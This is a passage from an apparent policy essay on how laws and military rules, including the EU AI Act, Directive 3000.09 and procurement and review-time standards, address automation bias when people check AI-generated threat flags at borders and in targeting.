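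The regulator also needs to know what the right decision was before it can call a decision biased. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose developer treats a selection rate for women below 80% of the men's rate as a sign of unfairness. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below that threshold. A manager might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics. The developer, the manager and a court could therefore each apply a different standard.

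Some threat flags can be proved wrong, as when fingerprints show that a traveller is not the man in a police alert. But nobody may ever learn whether a traveller turned away because of a risk score would have committed a crime. Agencies can avoid this problem by using test cases, where they know the answer in advance. Suppose reviewers see 100 harmless cases with a false flag and 100 similar cases without one, and they judge 30 of the first group and 10 of the second to be threats. The flag has raised the error rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 31. The regulator could measure the effect this way, but the Act does not say how large an effect breaks the law.

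Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend for now on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions given to reviewers and the time stamps on their decisions. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The standards would then change as evidence improves, and would cover algorithm aversion too. But researchers still disagree about when warnings and explanations help, so a provider could probably find a study to support almost any design.

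The Act's narrow focus on over-reliance could also lead reviewers to reject too many of the software's flags. A provider worried about breaking the rule might emphasise the software's uncertainty so heavily that officers dismiss real threats. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to handing decisions to machines.

They identify another gap in the Act's definition of high risk. A provider can declare, without a regulator's prior approval, that a listed system poses no significant risk, provided the system does only certain limited tasks. This exception can cover software that is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review, but automation bias can cause the software to influence the assessment anyway. The European Commission narrows this gap at the border by denying the exception to software that flags individual travellers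 for further checks.

Even a proven breach may bring little penalty, because each EU country decides how far fines apply to its own public authorities. A government could exempt the border agency whose workload caused the mistake.

A wrongly flagged traveller may find data-protection law easier to use. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's top court considered whether the final decision depended decisively on an automated score, even if a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a review could meet Article 14 and still fail this test. The traveller would have to show how much weight the score carried, which is easier than proving a psychological bias. Police data fall under separate rules, so this route would not cover every flag.

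### Directive 3000.09 and targeting software

Military reviewers already have a binding duty under international humanitarian law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, so the rule does not specify how long a review must take or how many reviewers it needs.

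The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), is more specific about equipment. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and see the system's status. The armed services must test the system under realistic conditions, retest it after changes, and certify that operators know what it can do.

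The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the appropriate level varies with the situation. Some flexibility is sensible, because air-defence crews have far less time than planners. But commanders could allow either two minutes or 20 to review a flag and still claim to comply.

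The directive covers a threat flag only if the software that raises it is part of a weapon system. It covers weapons that mark possible targets for an operator or rank the targets chosen, and it classes them as semi-autonomous if the operator still decides what to attack. It therefore covers a Patriot display that labels a track as a missile for the crew to approve.

The directive probably excludes Maven. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons and the related equipment, people and services needed for self-sufficiency. A launcher can operate without Maven, which supports Rosen and Anderson-Samways's reading that the directive leaves out decision-support systems. The opposite reading becomes more plausible as targeting software sends coordinates and orders directly to firing units. Tan considers it unclear how the directive's definitions apply to AI agents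 that propose courses of action to commanders.

If Maven were a weapon system under the directive, replacing its language models in 2026 would have triggered the directive's rules on testing changes. Other Pentagon rules may require such tests, but an analyst reviewing a Maven flag can't rely on the directive to require them.

The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report and explain each waiver within 30 days, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence law (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review, so the waiver reports will show little about how people check threat flags.

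On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could endanger US and allied troops, particularly if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes both the order and an earlier Pentagon policy that requires suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Under that policy, a supplier can't insist on stricter human review than the law requires, so the government's own rules matter more.

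### International commitments

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general, whereas the directive covers only weapons. It calls on states to train people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. These people include commanders who approve strikes and may never have seen the software make a mistake. The United States initiated the declaration and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding and creates no inspectors.

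Evidence for the declaration's training provision is limited. Warnings worked in some experiments but not in others, and general lessons about AI may help less than practice with the errors a particular system makes. A state could meet the provision with either an annual slide presentation or regular tests on false flags.

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also discussed working texts that included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. The talks mainly concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so even a strong treaty might not cover software that only recommends a target to a person.

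Governments did not agree to negotiate such a treaty at the convention's review conference in November 2026. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that most states initially supported talks on a binding protocol by 2028. The conference needed consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". On 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours binding rules, but news reports agree on the main result. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding.

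The decision therefore gives reviewers no new duties on automation bias. A later instrument could include some, but any participating state, including Russia and the United States, could block them.

### Decision logs and audits

A log can show whether a reviewer opened the evidence, how long the review took and whether the software changed the reviewer's answer. Auditors could use it to find mistakes the first reviewer never noticed. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act requires logs that record each period of use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it.

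An audit needs enough cases to be informative. Suppose an inspector rechecks 100 randomly chosen flags that reviewers confirmed. If 5% of confirmations were wrong, the sample would almost certainly contain at least one mistake, but if only 1% were wrong, it would contain none 37% of the time. The inspector also needs better evidence than the reviewer had, such as a newer photograph, because someone working from the same evidence may repeat the mistake.

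Logs could help settle disputed cases such as Minab, but there is less evidence that keeping them prevents errors. A reviewer who knows that the software records every click may open each file without reading it, and time stamps can show how long a file was open but not how much of that time the reviewer spent checking it.

Publishing the logs could show an enemy or smuggler what the software fails to detect. This is a serious objection to publication, but a weaker one to letting inspectors with security clearance examine the logs. The AI Act similarly puts border and police entries in a non-public section of its register of high-risk systems. Agencies could publish error totals without the details, much as Germany publishes passenger-data totals.

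The inspector also needs access to staffing plans and orders, because the log may not show who set the time limit.

### Minimum review times and caps on volume

A minimum review time would address the hurried checks that Abraham's sources in Gaza described. It would also force commanders to make a staffing choice they can currently avoid. The figures in the table are for reviewers who work eight hours a day and have no other duties, with one reviewer checking each flag.

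| Minimum time per flag | Most flags 20 reviewers could check in a day | Reviewers needed for 1,000 flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4,800 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 960 | 21 |
| 20 minutes | 480 | 42 |
| 30 minutes | 320 | 63 |

Requiring two reviewers for every flag would halve the middle column and roughly double the last.

No one has tested a minimum review time on people who review threat flags for a living. The closest evidence comes from the meal experiment, in which people accepted wrong advice less often when they had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. They could think about the question before they saw an answer, but an analyst who has already seen the word "launcher" may spend the extra minutes looking for reasons to agree.

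A fixed minimum can also take time away from difficult flags. In the earlier example, 20 reviewers spent two minutes on each of 900 easy flags, which left 78 minutes for each of the 100 difficult ones. A five-minute minimum would reduce that to 51 minutes. Agencies could limit this loss by applying the minimum only to flags that might lead to a strike or detention, though someone would have to identify those flags first.

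Air defence is the clearest case against a universal minimum review time, because a crew with six seconds to stop a missile cannot wait two minutes. Commanders could still use a minimum for planned strikes on fixed sites such as the compound at Minab, where a short delay would often do less harm.

Capping the number of flags leaves reviewers free to divide their time, but someone must decide which flags to drop. If the software keeps only the highest scores, the cap works like a stricter threshold, so more real threats go unexamined. Queuing the excess flags avoids this when the threats aren't urgent, but at a border it could leave a harmless passenger waiting for hours.

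Either rule would be hard to enforce during a war. Commanders could declare most flags urgent, and outsiders would rarely see the records needed to challenge those decisions.

### Procurement standards

Buyers can demand evidence of how reviewers perform with the software before they pay for it. Accuracy tests alone are not enough, because a good model may still produce poor results when people use it. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, for example, people who used the simulated system were much less accurate than the system itself.

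The defence law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a common assessment framework for its AI models by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum level of performance. The law defines major systems as those with at least 500 users a year, excluding those used only for research and testing. Maven easily qualifies. A targeting tool used by 50 specialists could make equally deadly mistakes but would not have to meet the January 2028 deadline.

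A useful standard would require testing experienced reviewers on correct flags, incorrect flags and threats that the software missed. The test would compare their answers with and without the software, under a realistic workload. It should include rare errors from an otherwise reliable tool.

The Pentagon objects to slow approval mainly because it wants to adopt AI quickly. A January 2026 strategy memo from the defence secretary contained the phrase "speed wins", and the president called for faster adoption of new models from several suppliers in a June order. Annual or two-year assessments would fit poorly with models that change every few months. A unit could instead keep a secret set of old cases with known answers and use them to test the software with some of its own reviewers whenever the software changed. This would take days rather than years, but it would miss kinds of error that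 the old cases did not contain.

Secrecy could weaken even a good standard. If the supplier, buyer and testers all work under the same secrecy, they may face more pressure to approve a system than to report its faults. Testers would have less reason to hide a bad result if they reported to someone other than the programme's manager.

### Named responsible officers

Naming a responsible officer in advance is meant to stop people who share a decision from leaving the checking to one another. The House of Representatives' draft of the 2027 defence law would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The requirement would apply to AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous weapons, according to Basumallik and colleagues, who examined the draft in July 2026. The Senate's draft policy was more detailed.

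Laboratory research on chains of command offers some support, but it does not show that putting an officer's name on a form makes the officer check better. At Minab, requiring a senior officer's approval reportedly did not stop commanders from bypassing the database warnings.

A form that named only the analyst could make the analyst the scapegoat that Elish warns about. A better record would also name whoever set the score threshold, accepted the software's error rate and decided how many reviewers to employ. The House draft deals mainly with authorising and supervising force, so it might not apply to the staff officer who made those earlier choices.

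Armed forces can record names without publishing them, which addresses most concerns about secrecy and officers' safety. Enforcement is harder, because the officer's superiors usually decide whether to investigate, and they may share the blame. Units also need to know what the named officer must do. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, has published five draft procedures for AI-assisted targeting at unit level, ahead of formal doctrine.

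### Stricter limits on civilian harm

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky propose stricter limits on civilian harm for strikes that AI helps to plan because, they argue, faster production of targets erodes restraint. Under the law of armed conflict, the expected civilian harm is normally weighed against the military advantage for each attack separately, and must not be excessive. A force can therefore judge every strike lawful and still cause far more harm in total once software lets it carry out many more strikes.

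Suppose a headquarters can prepare 10 targets a day by hand and the average strike is expected to kill one civilian, for an expected toll of 10 deaths a day. If software lets the staff strike 100 targets a day with the same expected harm from each, the toll rises to 100. To keep it at 10, expected deaths per strike would have to fall to 0.1. Commanders may also have chosen the most valuable targets because they could prepare only a few, and a long list makes it easier to add minor ones.

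The Somalia figures fit the concern about volume, although looser rules may explain the additional strikes equally well as Maven. Shereshevsky's own experiment complicates the argument about restraint, because Israeli personnel were warier of AI intelligence than of human intelligence. However, they judged separate scenarios and were not working in a headquarters with many new targets waiting for approval.

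A stricter limit would do little for people whom the software mistakes for fighters. If the staff believes that the drilling truck is a launcher with four soldiers aboard and nobody nearby, the estimate is zero. Including the chance of error gives a more honest figure:

expected civilian deaths = bystanders expected to die + (chance the flag is wrong × civilians who would die at the target if it is)

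With a one-in-ten chance of error and four drillers in the truck, the estimate rises from zero to 0.4 deaths per strike, or 40 deaths over 100 similar strikes. The calculation would convert a known error rate into expected deaths, but a commander could not use it to excuse a doubtful target, because the duty to verify the target still applies.

The limit might also have perverse effects. A commander could avoid it by reporting that an analyst found a target when software found it and the analyst only confirmed it. Another might stop using a program that warns of a nearby school if using it made the strike subject to the stricter limit. Applying the same limit to every strike would remove both incentives, but governments are likely to resist that most when they believe they are losing a war.
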